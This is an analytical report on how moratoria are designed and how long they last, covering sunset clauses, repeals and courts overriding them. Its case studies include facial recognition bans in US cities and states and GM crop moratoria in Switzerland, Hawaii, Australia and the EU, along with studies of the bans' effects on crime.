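The displacement rate can be used to estimate how much a local halt reduces an activity worldwide. Suppose the halt covers a share *s* of the world's activity, and a proportion *c* of that covered activity actually stops. The reduction inside is then *s* × *c*. If the displacement rate is *d*, activity elsewhere rises by *s* × *c* × *d*. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

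**Net global reduction = share covered × compliance × (1 − displacement rate)**

Compliance here means the share of covered activity that stops, whether because of a legal order or because people no longer see a reason to continue, as with European field trials.

For example, suppose a region has 30% of the world's field trials and three-quarters of them stop. The 30% is an assumption, but three-quarters is close to the fall in European trials. If 44% of the halted trials moved elsewhere, the same share as BASF's jobs, trials worldwide would fall by 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.56, or about 13%. They would fall by 22.5% if none moved, and wouldn't fall at all if all of them moved. If other countries also cut back, by a tenth as much as the region did, *d* would be −0.1 and the worldwide fall would be nearly 25%.

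The answer depends heavily on *d*, which is the hardest number to measure and can change over time. BASF moved its headquarters more than 13 years after the EU stopped approving GM crops, so anyone measuring displacement in the first few years would have missed the jobs that moved with it.

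## Sunset clauses: which moratoria lapsed and which were renewed

Many legislators limit a moratorium in advance with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless they renew it. The clause shifts the need to act from the moratorium's opponents to its supporters. Opponents of a permanent ban need a sponsor, a bill and a majority to repeal it, but opponents of a temporary one only have to wait. Its supporters must assemble a majority again, perhaps from different members and after the event that won them the first vote has faded from memory. Legislators who stay away from the vote to avoid taking sides therefore help a temporary ban expire, whereas they would help keep a permanent one in place.

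### How long a renewable halt lasts

Suppose a moratorium runs for *T* years at a time, and each time it expires legislators renew it with probability *p*. The first term is certain. A second follows with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The average length is the sum of these terms:

**T + pT + p²T + … = T / (1 − p)**

A three-year moratorium with a 50% chance of renewal each time it expires lasts six years on average (3 ÷ 0.5), and half of all such moratoria end after the first three years. Raising the chance of renewal to 90% raises the average to 30 years (3 ÷ 0.1), while doubling the term only doubles the average. Supporters therefore usually gain more from a reliable majority than from a longer first term.

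The model assumes that *p* is the same for every renewal in every place, which is unrealistic. Suppose that half of all three-year moratoria have a 90% chance of renewal and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is still 50%, but the average length is almost 17 years instead of six, because the durable half lasts so long. One renewal is good evidence that a moratorium belongs to the durable half, so its chance of a second renewal is 82%. The real cases look more like this mixture than like moratoria that all have the same chance of renewal.

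### California's body camera ban

California's AB 1215 barred police from using facial recognition with cameras that officers wear or carry. Phil Ting, a member of the State Assembly, introduced it in February 2019 without an end date. The State Senate amended it to expire in 2027, then brought the date forward to 2023, and passed it by 22 votes to 15, as the Tenth Amendment Center reported. The ban took effect on 1 January 2020. It also stopped officers from asking another agency to run a search on this footage for them, which several city bans did not prevent.

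No California police force was known to be using facial recognition with body cameras in 2019, so the ban on that use was preventive. But the ban also covered phones, and it ended a large programme in San Diego County. Records obtained by EFF show that investigators in the county had 1,309 phones and tablets that could identify a face on the spot. They ran more than 65,000 scans between 2016 and 2018 against about 1.8 million mugshots, according to Voice of San Diego, a local news site. Nine days before the ban began, the San Diego Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition Devices* (2019) told officers to stop using the application on 1 January "as a result of the passage" of AB 1215.

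The ban's effect on police work is harder to establish. The California Legislature's *Law enforcement* (2023), a bill to restore the ban, describes San Diego's programme as having produced no arrests or prosecutions in seven years. But none of the police agencies that Voice of San Diego surveyed had tracked whether scans led to arrests, so the claim may reflect missing records. Officers did lose time, because after the ban they had to drive some people to the station to identify them, according to a San Diego police captain.

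### Two votes short

In 2022 State Senator Steven Bradford proposed SB 1038, which would have made the ban permanent. Its sponsors knew that renewal might look like a new restriction. ACLU California Action's *SB 1038 Messaging* (2022) advised supporters to repeatedly emphasise "the continuation of a protective status quo". That was a fair description politically, although the ban was due to end under existing law.

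The Senate voted 19 to 9 in favour on 26 May 2022, with twelve members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022). The bill failed because it needed 21 votes in the 40-member chamber. Support had fallen by three votes since 2019, and opposition by six. If AB 1215 had been permanent, the nine opponents would have needed twelve more votes to repeal it.

Two of the senators who abstained, Brian Jones and Ben Hueso, had supported the original ban, and their votes would have been enough to save it. Jones's office told Voice of San Diego that he had abstained "because the studies are still pending". Hueso's office gave no reason. Bradford had offered at the last minute to accept a three-year extension, but his legislative director said even this was too long for some members.

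The politics had changed since 2019. Crime had risen during the pandemic, and several governments elsewhere were loosening their restrictions. Officials also cited federal research finding that the technology had become more accurate. The state sheriffs' association argued that a ban was short-sighted at a time of mass shootings and brazen thefts. The ban lapsed, although staff of the Senate's public safety committee had received no evidence that it had significantly hampered the police in its first two years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034 (Wilson)* (2023).

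### Neither a ban nor rules

In February 2023, Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed bringing the ban back for ten years with AB 1034. The privacy committee cut this to three, reasoning that the technology was changing quickly and that legislators should look at it again. In May the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 17, the smallest possible majority of its 80 members, with 22 absent or not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1034* (2023). A Senate committee approved it, but in September a senator had it moved to the inactive file. In August 2024 legislators deleted the whole text and used the bill number for a labour law on the construction industry.

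Ting, who had written the original ban, did not support another one. He did not think a ban or a moratorium could pass, so he proposed to regulate the technology instead. "With the ban expiring, we actually have no safeguards," he said in Government Technology's *California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech*. Under his bill, AB 642, which had no sunset clause, police could use only software that had correctly matched at least 98% of faces in federal tests. They would need trained staff and a published policy, and could not arrest someone based on a match alone.

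AB 642 also failed, in February 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 642* (2023). A similar bill, AB 1814, died in a Senate committee that August. The ACLU led more than 70 groups against it because they thought weak rules would legitimise the technology. In *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, 2024), two ACLU staff members counted it as the third such bill to fail in five years. They read these failures as a mandate for a ban, but the legislature had also just refused to pass one. Each side could block the other's bill, so California still had no statewide rule on body cameras after the moratorium expired.

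Even so, the expiry did not immediately bring the technology back. In late 2022, none of the local police agencies surveyed by Voice of San Diego planned to resume using it in 2023, though none ruled it out. By then the city of San Diego had its own surveillance law, which remained in place after the state moratorium expired and requires an impact report, public meetings and a council vote before the police can acquire such a tool.

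### Baltimore's ban on private use

Baltimore's council passed an unusually strict facial recognition ban in June 2021, by 13 votes to 2 according to the trade magazine SDM. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Baltimore City's Ban on Facial Recognition Now in Effect* (2021) explains that the ban covered residents, businesses and most city agencies, and that private offenders risked up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. The police could still search the state's face database, because their department was legally a state agency and the council had no authority over it.

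Kristerfer Burnett, the council member behind Baltimore's facial recognition ban, presented it as a pause for study. A task force would consider rules for the technology or a permanent ban, according to Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition* (2021). The sunset clause in *Baltimore City Code* ended the ban on 31 December 2022 unless the council extended it. The council could do so for five years, but only after commissioning a study, holding public hearings, and finding that the ban was still in the public interest.

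These conditions made renewing the ban harder than passing it. A council member who wanted the ban to end did not have to dispute the study's findings, because the council could not extend the ban without a study. The ban expired after about 16 months. The council had taken no action to keep it, according to Hunton's *Baltimore’s Ban on Private Sector Use of Facial Recognition Technology Expires*.

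Burnett blamed a lack of political will. The city had just recorded more than 300 homicides for the eighth year in a row, and many colleagues thought the police needed more tools, he told Baltimore Beat. The police department had lobbied hard against the ban even though it was exempt, arguing that the ban prevented it from acquiring new technology. Burnett then proposed a weaker bill that would have required the city to report on its surveillance and set up a community advisory committee. After 547 days, the bill fell one vote short, according to The Baltimore Banner, and one opponent cited concerns the police had raised.

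### Switzerland's five renewals

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on GM farming in November 2005. Parliament has extended it five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now the end of 2030. In 2025 the lower house approved the latest extension by 153 to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025), and nobody in the upper house voted against it.

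The moratorium covers commercial growing. It does not apply to field trials or to imported food and animal feed, and Switzerland has authorised one GM soya and three GM maize varieties for import, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the SECB, the government's expert committee on biosafety. The government exempted research so that scientists could use the five years to find out what GM crops could do and what risks they carried, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant la modification de la loi sur le génie génétique* (2021).

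It therefore commissioned a 12-million-franc national research programme, NRP 59, which funded 30 projects between 2007 and 2011. Eleven used GM wheat, maize and strawberries to study environmental risks and found no harm to beneficial organisms, microorganisms or soil fertility, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*. To assess health risks, the researchers reviewed more than 1,000 existing studies rather than running experiments, and found no danger. They also reported that the economic benefit for Swiss farmers was "modest".

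The research was slow to start, and the government asked for the first extension so that the programme could finish "without political pressure". But in February 2012, six months before the programme published its findings, Markus Ritter, a farmer and member of parliament, proposed a second extension, to 2017. His motion was backed by 121 of the 200 members of the lower house, and the government was willing to accept it, according to TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians*.

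### Why favourable findings did not end it

Most of the reasons for renewal did not depend on the crops being dangerous, though some opponents did dispute the science. Greenpeace argued that the health studies were too short to detect long-term effects and that industry had often paid for them. The government justified the 2013 extension by public opposition to GM food and by the value of a GM-free reputation to Swiss farming. Only about a quarter of Swiss consumers were willing to eat GM plants. An executive member of the farmers' union said that its members did not object to GM crops in principle, but that the crops had to make ecological, agricultural and economic sense and did not yet do so. A finding that the crops were safe addressed only some of these concerns, and the finding of modest benefits supported the farmers' position.

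When the government consulted on another extension in 2020 and 2021, 80% of responses were in favour and 11% against. Most responses came from organisations and authorities, so they indicate how broad the coalition was but do not measure public opinion. All 25 cantons that replied supported the extension, as did most farming groups, food companies, retailers and consumer associations. The government's biosafety experts opposed it. Several universities and research bodies declined to take a position on the moratorium, arguing that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

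Renewing the moratorium has also made it harder to end. In 2016 the government proposed zones where farmers could grow GM crops, along with rules to keep them apart from other crops. Parliament rejected the plan, extended the moratorium, and removed the government's duty to prepare such rules. This left farmers and regulators no better prepared for the moratorium to end, which gave supporters a reason to renew it again.

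Parliament later amended the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 21 March 2003 on Non-Human Gene Technology* (2003) to require the government to submit a draft law by mid-2024 on approving plants made with newer breeding techniques. In October 2024 the government was still planning to send a bill to parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*. A parliamentary committee proposed extending the moratorium by two years to cover the delay. The government asked for five years, arguing that Switzerland should not be left with a gap in its rules, and got them.

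The next renewal may be harder. Swiss farmers depend heavily on seed varieties from the EU, whose new law will treat many gene-edited plants as conventional ones. Schuller (2026) reported in *Gentech* that supporters and opponents of the technology in Switzerland called for action after the European Parliament's vote in June.

### New York, Australia and Italy

Unlike Baltimore's moratorium, New York State's moratorium on facial recognition in schools continued by default. The legislature ordered a state study and kept the technology out of schools until the education commissioner had considered the result, so any delay prolonged the moratorium. The study found that the risks might outweigh the benefits, and the commissioner banned the technology in schools. Districts may still decide for themselves about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

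In Australia a national regulator decides whether GM crops are safe, and states may restrict them only to protect their markets. An independent economic review commissioned by South Australia found that the state's moratorium had cost farmers money without earning them the higher prices supporters had promised. The state then ended the moratorium on the mainland before its expiry date but kept it on Kangaroo Island, whose farmers had a market for GM-free canola. New South Wales let its moratorium lapse. Tasmania, which promotes its food exports as GM-free, extended its own.

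In 2021, Italy's parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places by businesses and public authorities. The suspension was to last until parliament passed a full law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. Parliament didn't pass one in time and extended the suspension to the end of 2025. Police could still use the cameras against crime if the data protection authority approved, so police, the strongest opponents of the American bans, had less reason to oppose this one. Without another extension, businesses will again be subject only to general data protection law. Live use by police is also subject to the EU's AI Act, which has restricted it to a short list of serious cases since February 2025.

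### Companies that set their own terms

The three companies that withdrew facial recognition from the police in June 2020 set different terms. Amazon halted police use for one year, hoping Congress would pass rules in that time. Congress did not, and in 2021 Amazon extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until the United States had a national law, while IBM's exit had no end date. In 2019 the body camera maker Axon had already said it would not add the technology to its cameras "for the foreseeable future", according to the ACLU of Southern California, which let the company decide when to end the commitment.

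A company needs no legislative majority to extend its halt. Amazon could do it with an announcement, whereas Bradford could not win an extension with 19 votes. But a company can end its halt just as easily, and customers and campaigners who object have no vote and usually no right to sue. The companies' promises also helped supporters of legal bans for a time. The sponsors of AB 1034 cited all four companies as evidence that facial recognition was too risky for police use.

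### Whether a required study predicts the result

| Moratorium | Term | Study or review | If nobody acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, police body cameras | 3 years | None required | The ban ended | Lapsed |
| Baltimore, private use | About 16 months | Required before renewal | The ban ended | Lapsed |
| Switzerland, GM farming | 3 to 5 years at a time | National research programme | Growers could apply for permits | Renewed five times, to 2030 |
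| New York, schools | Until a study and a decision | Required before any use | The halt continued | Permanent ban on facial recognition |
| Australian states, GM farming | Fixed terms | Independent economic review in South Australia | The halt ended | Ended early in most of South Australia; lapsed in New South Wales; extended in Tasmania |
| Italy, public places | About 2 years | None required | The halt ended | Extended once, to the end of 2025 |
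| Amazon, police sales | 1 year | None | Sales could resume | Extended indefinitely |

A study requirement does not predict whether a moratorium survives. Baltimore and New York both required studies, but Baltimore's ban lapsed and New York's halt became permanent. Among the moratoria without a study requirement, California's lapsed while Italy's and Amazon's continued. So few cases could easily hide a weak effect, but a strong one should be visible.

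A study's findings are a slightly better guide to the outcome, since New York and South Australia both followed their reviews. Switzerland did not, probably because NRP 59 concentrated on safety while the moratorium rested largely on consumer choice and the reputation of Swiss food. South Australia's reviewers tested the state's legal reason for its moratorium, which was that farmers earned more by staying GM-free. They found that most did not, which left the moratorium's supporters with few arguments. A study seems most likely to settle the matter if it tests legislators' actual reason for the halt.

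The attitudes of the technology's would-be users fit the outcomes better. Swiss farmers wanted to keep the moratorium on GM crops, and parliament renewed it by large majorities. Grain growers in South Australia wanted GM canola and got it. The police fought the bans in California and Baltimore, and both lapsed. Italy, which let its police keep using the cameras under supervision, extended its halt. This could partly reflect public opinion, since Swiss farmers might have wanted GM seed if their customers had been willing to buy the crops. But farmers and police forces are also organised and permanent, so they are still lobbying when a sunset date arrives, whereas a protest movement may not be.

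The default matters most when legislators are divided or busy. In Switzerland the majority was so large that the default hardly mattered. California's senators, however, would probably not have repealed a permanent ban in 2022, since only nine voted against renewing the temporary one. But AB 1215 might never have passed without an end date, because the Senate shortened its term twice before approving it by seven votes. If so, the sunset clause that ended California's ban in 2023 also made its three years in force possible.

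## Repeal and override by higher authorities

A moratorium with no end date lasts until someone with the power to end it does. New Orleans and Virginia repealed their facial recognition bans in 2022, less than two years after passing them. Hawaii's counties wanted to keep their restrictions on GM crops, but federal courts overturned them. The EU lost most of a WTO case over its halt to GM approvals but changed very little afterward.

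### New Orleans

The New Orleans council reversed its 19-month-old ban on 21 July 2022, by four votes to two. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, had asked for the change because of a rise in killings. Homicide reports over two years were 67% higher than in the previous two, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Council member Eugene Green introduced the new ordinance, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic groups supported it, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022).

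The police offered individual cases as evidence. Sergeant David Barnes told the council about a suspected serial rapist whose picture detectives had obtained during the ban. *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), from the Security Industry Association, an industry lobby, says detectives identified him much later from DNA, after another abduction and rape. If a facial recognition search would have found him sooner, the ban did serious harm in that case. But nobody showed that the technology would reduce killings, and the ACLU of Louisiana says the police and the ordinance's sponsors admitted they had no evidence that it would. Killings had also risen in cities that never banned it.

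The new ordinance lets police use facial recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes, from murder to stalking, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. A match alone cannot justify an arrest or a search warrant, and supervisors have to review searches. Council members J.P. Morrell and Lesli Harris also wanted to require a judge's approval to use the technology, regular police reports on whether it worked, and a guarantee that police would not use it against same-sex couples or people seeking abortions. The council passed the ordinance without these changes, and Green said the council could make them later. The ordinance kept live surveillance illegal, but from 2023 officers received live alerts from Project NOLA.

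### Virginia

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from using facial recognition until another statute authorised it and gave each force "exclusive control" of its system. Most forces relied on Clearview AI, so Lashrecse Aird, who wrote the law, called it a "de facto ban", according to Fairfax Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*. The state police were exempt, and local forces could apply to them to use the technology in a case, FFXnow (2022) reported.

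In March 2022, after eight months, the legislature voted to replace the ban. Clearview had hired six lobbyists, according to Virginia Mercury reporting cited by Biometric Update. State Senator Scott Surovell, who sponsored the replacement, said developers had little input into the first law. Several legislators said they had seen the ban as temporary while they evaluated the technology, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Their view was reasonable, since the 2021 law took the form of a directive moratorium. Aird, by then out of office, thought the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

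Lobbying alone probably doesn't explain the result. A majority of each party voted for the new law in both chambers, as did every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus, according to Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Supporters cited an unsolved murder at a cash machine in Falls Church, where police had little evidence beyond photos of the suspect. They also cited a facial recognition search, made before the ban, that helped show a man had been in jail during a gang assault where an eyewitness had placed him. Opponents pointed to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit.

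Both sides could cite federal tests. NIST had found large improvements in accuracy, and the Department of Homeland Security found little difference across skin tones. In the same month, the agency that oversees federal contractors reported that major products disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

The new law lists 14 authorised uses and bars police from tracking an identified person in public in real time. Officers cannot cite a match in a warrant application, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. An operator who runs an unauthorised search commits a misdemeanour and loses their job after a second offence. The Code of Virginia also requires the software to score at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test, with minimal variation across demographic groups.

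The 98% rule is weaker than it sounds, because a true positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Williams went to jail because the software suggested the wrong person, and a program can have a high true positive rate and still produce false positives like that one. The rule on warrants gives people like Williams more protection, because it requires police to find other evidence.

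Virginia police forces could start using facial recognition in January 2023, once the state police had published a model policy, but hardly any did. No force reported a search for 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus forces and got 154 usable replies. Three forces said they had used facial recognition. Two had not reported it because they were protecting continuing investigations, as the law allows, and the third did not know it had to report.

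Of the other 151 forces, 132 had never considered using the technology. Half of these said they lacked the money, and 57 had never thought of it. Only a few blamed the reporting rules or the model policy. Some forces may have used the technology without admitting it, but the survey asked explicitly about searches through other agencies and commercial services. For most small departments, the ban had probably prevented nothing, and repealing it made no practical difference.

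### Exceptions in Vermont and San Francisco

In 2021, a year after banning police use of facial recognition, Vermont kept the ban but added an exception for child sexual exploitation cases. An officer who has a picture of a victim or suspect may use the technology to search for that face in photos and videos that police have lawfully seized for the case. A seized computer can hold far more images than an officer could check by eye. The officer still cannot compare the face with mugshots or driving licences, so police cannot use the exception to find out a stranger's name.

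San Francisco's exception is much broader. Mayor London Breed put Proposition E on the March 2024 ballot, and about 54% of voters approved it. Breed argued for it by citing street crime and the hours officers spent on paperwork, not evidence about facial recognition. The ACLU and EFF opposed it. Besides opening the possible loophole for drones and public cameras, the measure lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy on it to the Board of Supervisors. Under the 2019 law, the board had to approve the policy first, but now the main safeguard is a review after police have begun to depend on the tool.

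### How many city bans remain

Nobody keeps an official register of facial recognition bans. A count of the known ones gives 21 cities and towns at the end of 2026:

| State | Places with a ban | Number |
|---|---|---|
| California | Alameda, Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco, Santa Cruz | 5 |
| Massachusetts | Boston, Brookline, Cambridge, Easthampton, Northampton, Somerville, Worcester | 7 |
| Other states | Anchorage, Austin, Bellingham, Jackson, Madison, Minneapolis, Portland (Maine), Portland (Oregon), Teaneck | 9 |

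King County in Washington State also has a ban. The count includes Madison, despite its exemptions, but leaves out New Orleans, Baltimore, Pittsburgh's licence rule and Springfield's time-bound moratorium. It would be too high if any council had repealed its ban without attracting attention. "About 20" is therefore safer than an exact figure, and it fits the Security Industry Association's 2024 count.

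Few city bans have been repealed, but new ones became rare after 2021. The assembly in Anchorage, Alaska, passed one in April 2023, although some accounts say that no city did so in 2022 or 2023. In West Lafayette, Indiana, a proposed ban failed twice within six months. Its sponsor, David Sanders, thought other officials were worried about low police morale.

### Hawaii's county restrictions

Hawaii's warm climate lets seed companies grow several generations of maize a year, so they ran many of their field trials there. In 2013 Kauai County required large farms to disclose their pesticide use and GM crops, and Hawaii County banned most new GM farming. In November 2014 Maui County's voters approved a moratorium on growing any GM crop until the county had studied the effects on health and the environment and the council had voted to lift it. The measure won by about 1,000 votes, although its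 opponents, funded mainly by Monsanto and Dow, had spent nearly $8 million.

The Maui moratorium never took effect. The companies sued within days, the county agreed not to enforce it while the case went on, and a federal judge struck it down in June 2015. In November 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against all three counties.

In *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016), the court held that federal law expressly forbids states and counties to add their own restrictions on experimental GM crops that the US Department of Agriculture still regulates as possible plant pests. Once the department has cleared a crop for commercial use, that prohibition no longer applies, so a state may restrict the crop. But the court held that Hawaii's counties could not, because the state's system for controlling harmful plants left no room for county rules. Hawaii had no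 statute specifically about GM crops, so the judges had to infer this from the state's other agricultural laws.

The judges acknowledged that GM crops raised well-documented concerns, such as the spread of modified genes to other plants, but they decided the case on the question of who had the power to act. More evidence of harm would not have saved the moratorium, but a state law giving counties the power to pass one could have saved the part that covered commercial crops. Campaigners turned to the state legislature, which in 2018 banned the insecticide chlorpyrifos, required users of the most hazardous pesticides to report what they applied, and created buffer zones around schools. These measures covered some of what Kauai had wanted, but did not restrict GM crops.

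A city that bans facial recognition in its own departments is less likely to lose in court than Maui was, because it is deciding what its own staff may buy and use, while Maui was trying to control what private companies did on their own land. States can still overrule a city. The current dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws is also about who may regulate.

### The WTO ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina, the three countries that brought the WTO case, all exported GM crops. They relied mainly on the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health, which lets countries require approval for a product but obliges them to finish the approval process without "undue delay". A country that restricts a product for health or environmental reasons must base the restriction on a risk assessment, but it may act provisionally when there is too little scientific evidence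 for one.

In its 2006 report, the panel found that the general halt had caused undue delay, including in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that better legislation was coming. The panel did not accept either as a reason to leave applications undecided, because the EU could have rejected a crop or approved it with conditions. It allowed that a general halt might be justified in some circumstances, for instance if new evidence cast doubt on all the products awaiting approval.

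The panel also ruled against nine national bans, in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. The EU's scientific committees had already assessed the crops, so the six governments could not claim a lack of evidence. None of them had produced a risk assessment that supported its ban.

The panel ruled for the complainants on delay and missing risk assessments, but did not oblige the EU to approve any particular crop. It made no recommendation about the general halt, which had ended in 2004. It declined to decide whether GM products were safe, whether they were "like" conventional ones under trade law, or whether the EU was entitled to require approval before sale. It also took no position on whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law.

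A WTO panel cannot strike down a law as the Ninth Circuit did, but if a country ignores a ruling, the countries that won the case can ask for permission to raise tariffs on its exports. In December 2006, a month after WTO members adopted the panel's report, EU ministers voted by a qualified majority to let Austria keep its bans on growing two GM maize varieties. France banned the growing of Monsanto's insect-resistant maize in 2008, and Germany did so in 2009. Canada and Argentina settled in return for regular talks with the EU about biotechnology, and the United States suspended its request to retaliate.

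The case may have encouraged the Commission to keep approving imports, which mattered most to the exporting countries, but it did little for cultivation. The Commission approved one new crop for planting, BASF's Amflora potato, in 2010. The company withdrew it two years later, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. Farmers were left with the one maize approved before the halt. Under the 2015 opt-out directive, governments no longer had to defend their bans on safety grounds, as they had failed to do before the panel.

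### San Diego's licence plate cameras

Support for limits on police technology has since grown again in some places, although the main target is now licence plate cameras. Several US cities ended contracts for them in 2026. San Diego had used cameras from the company Flock Safety since 2023, and its council voted 7–0 on 16 November to stop, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). It also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the police to use cameras in streetlights. The streetlight system dated from a $30 million plan a decade earlier to collect traffic and other data, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

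Three of the San Diego council members had voted for the Flock licence plate cameras in 2025. *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that Stephen Whitburn changed sides in October after months of complaints from residents, which gave opponents a majority. Later that month, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (Bowen, 2026) noted that the mayor could still veto the decision to end the cameras' use.

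Then it emerged that the police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer had allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdrew their support, which made the majority veto-proof, and the mayor said he would not use his veto. Campillo said the discovery "calls the entire program into question" and demanded an audit. The police replied that their policy allowed such searches and that they had made them in six misconduct investigations. This reply may have made matters worse, because it meant the existing rules permitted what had alarmed the council.

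As in 2020, police conduct changed votes. San Diego's opponents also had a vote already scheduled, because the city's surveillance law requires the council to review the police's tools every year. The council president moved the December review forward to November. Opponents elsewhere usually have to find a sponsor and persuade the council to take up the subject. The council renewed permission for dozens of other surveillance technologies on the same night, so its opposition was limited to two systems.

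### The federal bills

Members of Congress have tried to pass a national moratorium on facial recognition since June 2020, when Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office announced the first bill in *Jayapal Joins Colleagues In Introducing Bicameral Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2020). They tried again in 2021 and 2023. Representatives Jayapal, Rashida Tlaib and Ayanna Pressley and Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced the latest version in September 2026. It would bar federal agencies from using software that identifies people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed another law allowing it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). This makes it a directive moratorium, like Virginia's in 2021.

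The bill would keep unlawfully collected data out of court and let people sue if an agency misused their biometric information. States and cities could still pass their own laws. The 2021 version already included all of this, according to a summary by Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office (2021). The argument for the bill has changed more than the text. Its sponsors still cite false matches of Black and Asian people, but they now also emphasise immigration enforcement, including a face-matching phone app that federal immigration and border officers use. In February, several of them had proposed a narrower ban covering only ICE and CBP, which Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office announced in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026).

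Another Tlaib bill, the *Get the Flock Out of Our Communities Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers licence plate readers as well as facial recognition. It would give cities and states 30 days to remove any such system they had paid for with federal money.

The moratorium bill's supporters include Greg Casar, who wrote Austin's ban and now sits in the House. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so unless both chambers pass the bill before then, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time.

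## Measured effects on crime, farming and policy

New Orleans police asked the council to lift their facial recognition ban because killings were rising. After getting the technology back, they used it 13 times between October 2022 and July 2023 and made no arrests from it, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Thirteen searches are too few to show whether the technology works or to have had much effect on the murder rate. Research on other cities is only slightly more informative. According to RAND's *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025), the benefits "have yet to be measured and weighed against the existing risks".

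### Crime in eight Massachusetts cities

Researchers often estimate a ban's effect using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in places with a ban and subtracts the change in places without one. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without any bans.

In *Facing the Facts*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, Taliaferro (2025) applied this method to police records from 293 Massachusetts cities and towns between 2017 and 2023. Eight of them had barred their police from using facial recognition. Nearly all of the 12 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exception was property damage, which rose by 4.2 incidents per 100,000 people a month, though the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and about one of 12 estimates would reach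 that level by chance even if the bans had no effect.

The results also depend on the method. Taliaferro tried a second version designed for places that act at different times, and counted crimes by month, quarter and year:

| Version | Property damage | Robbery | Car theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, monthly | +4.2 (−0.7 to 9.2) | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.4 to 0.5) |
| Second version, monthly | +1.6 (−1.8 to 4.9) | −3.3 (−5.5 to −1.1) | −4.2 (−10.3 to 1.9) |
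| Second version, quarterly | +5.5 (−11.1 to 22.2) | −0.6 (−5.2 to 4.0) | +8.3 (−3.2 to 19.8) |
| Second version, yearly | +2.9 (−19.2 to 25.0) | −6.6 (−19.3 to 6.1) | +13.8 (−26.9 to 54.5) |

*Estimated change per 100,000 people in each period, with 95% intervals.*

The estimated effect on car theft changed from a fall to a rise when thefts were counted by quarter instead of by month, which should not happen if the effect is real. Robbery fell significantly in only one version of the analysis.

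Taliaferro also compared crime just before and just after the council votes in cities across the country. Property damage rose over the first three days but fell over the first 30. This comparison depends on exact dates, but the thesis gives two different dates for several cities. Cambridge's ban appears under both January and June 2020, and Springfield's dates are almost a year apart. The list also includes Baltimore, whose ban exempted the police.

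The main comparison has fewer errors of this kind but several weaknesses. The group has only eight cities, so one unusual city can shift the average, and standard formulas tend to understate the uncertainty. Half of the eight may also not have used the technology before their bans. Records the ACLU obtained of police requests to the state's licence-photo database show earlier use in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville but not in the other four. Some towns without bans, such as Chelsea and Newton, had also used the database. The thesis therefore measures the effect of passing a ban, which may be much smaller than the effect of taking the technology away from police who rely on it.

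Evasion would shrink the measured effect further. So would the state law that restricted searches throughout Massachusetts from July 2021, because it limited the comparison towns too. Worcester did not pass its ban until December 2021, when the state limits were already in force.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Homicides, shootings and car thefts rose across the United States in 2020 while other crimes fell, according to Doleac (2024). People who stayed at home were harder to burgle but left their cars unattended. Difference-in-differences can remove a shock like this if it affects both groups equally. That may not be true here, because the ban group contained the state's three largest cities, while the comparison group contained places like Aquinnah, an island town of a few hundred people. Some of Taliaferro's analysis stops in March 2020 to avoid the problem, but by then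 only four of the eight cities, not including Boston, had acted.

Taliaferro concludes that police should stop deploying the technology until there is better evidence for it. That is a defensible view about who should bear the burden of proof, but the data do not show that bans are harmless. For aggravated assault, the interval runs from a fall of 5.1 a month to a rise of 3.0, against a state average of 15.8, so the data are consistent with a substantial increase of almost a fifth.

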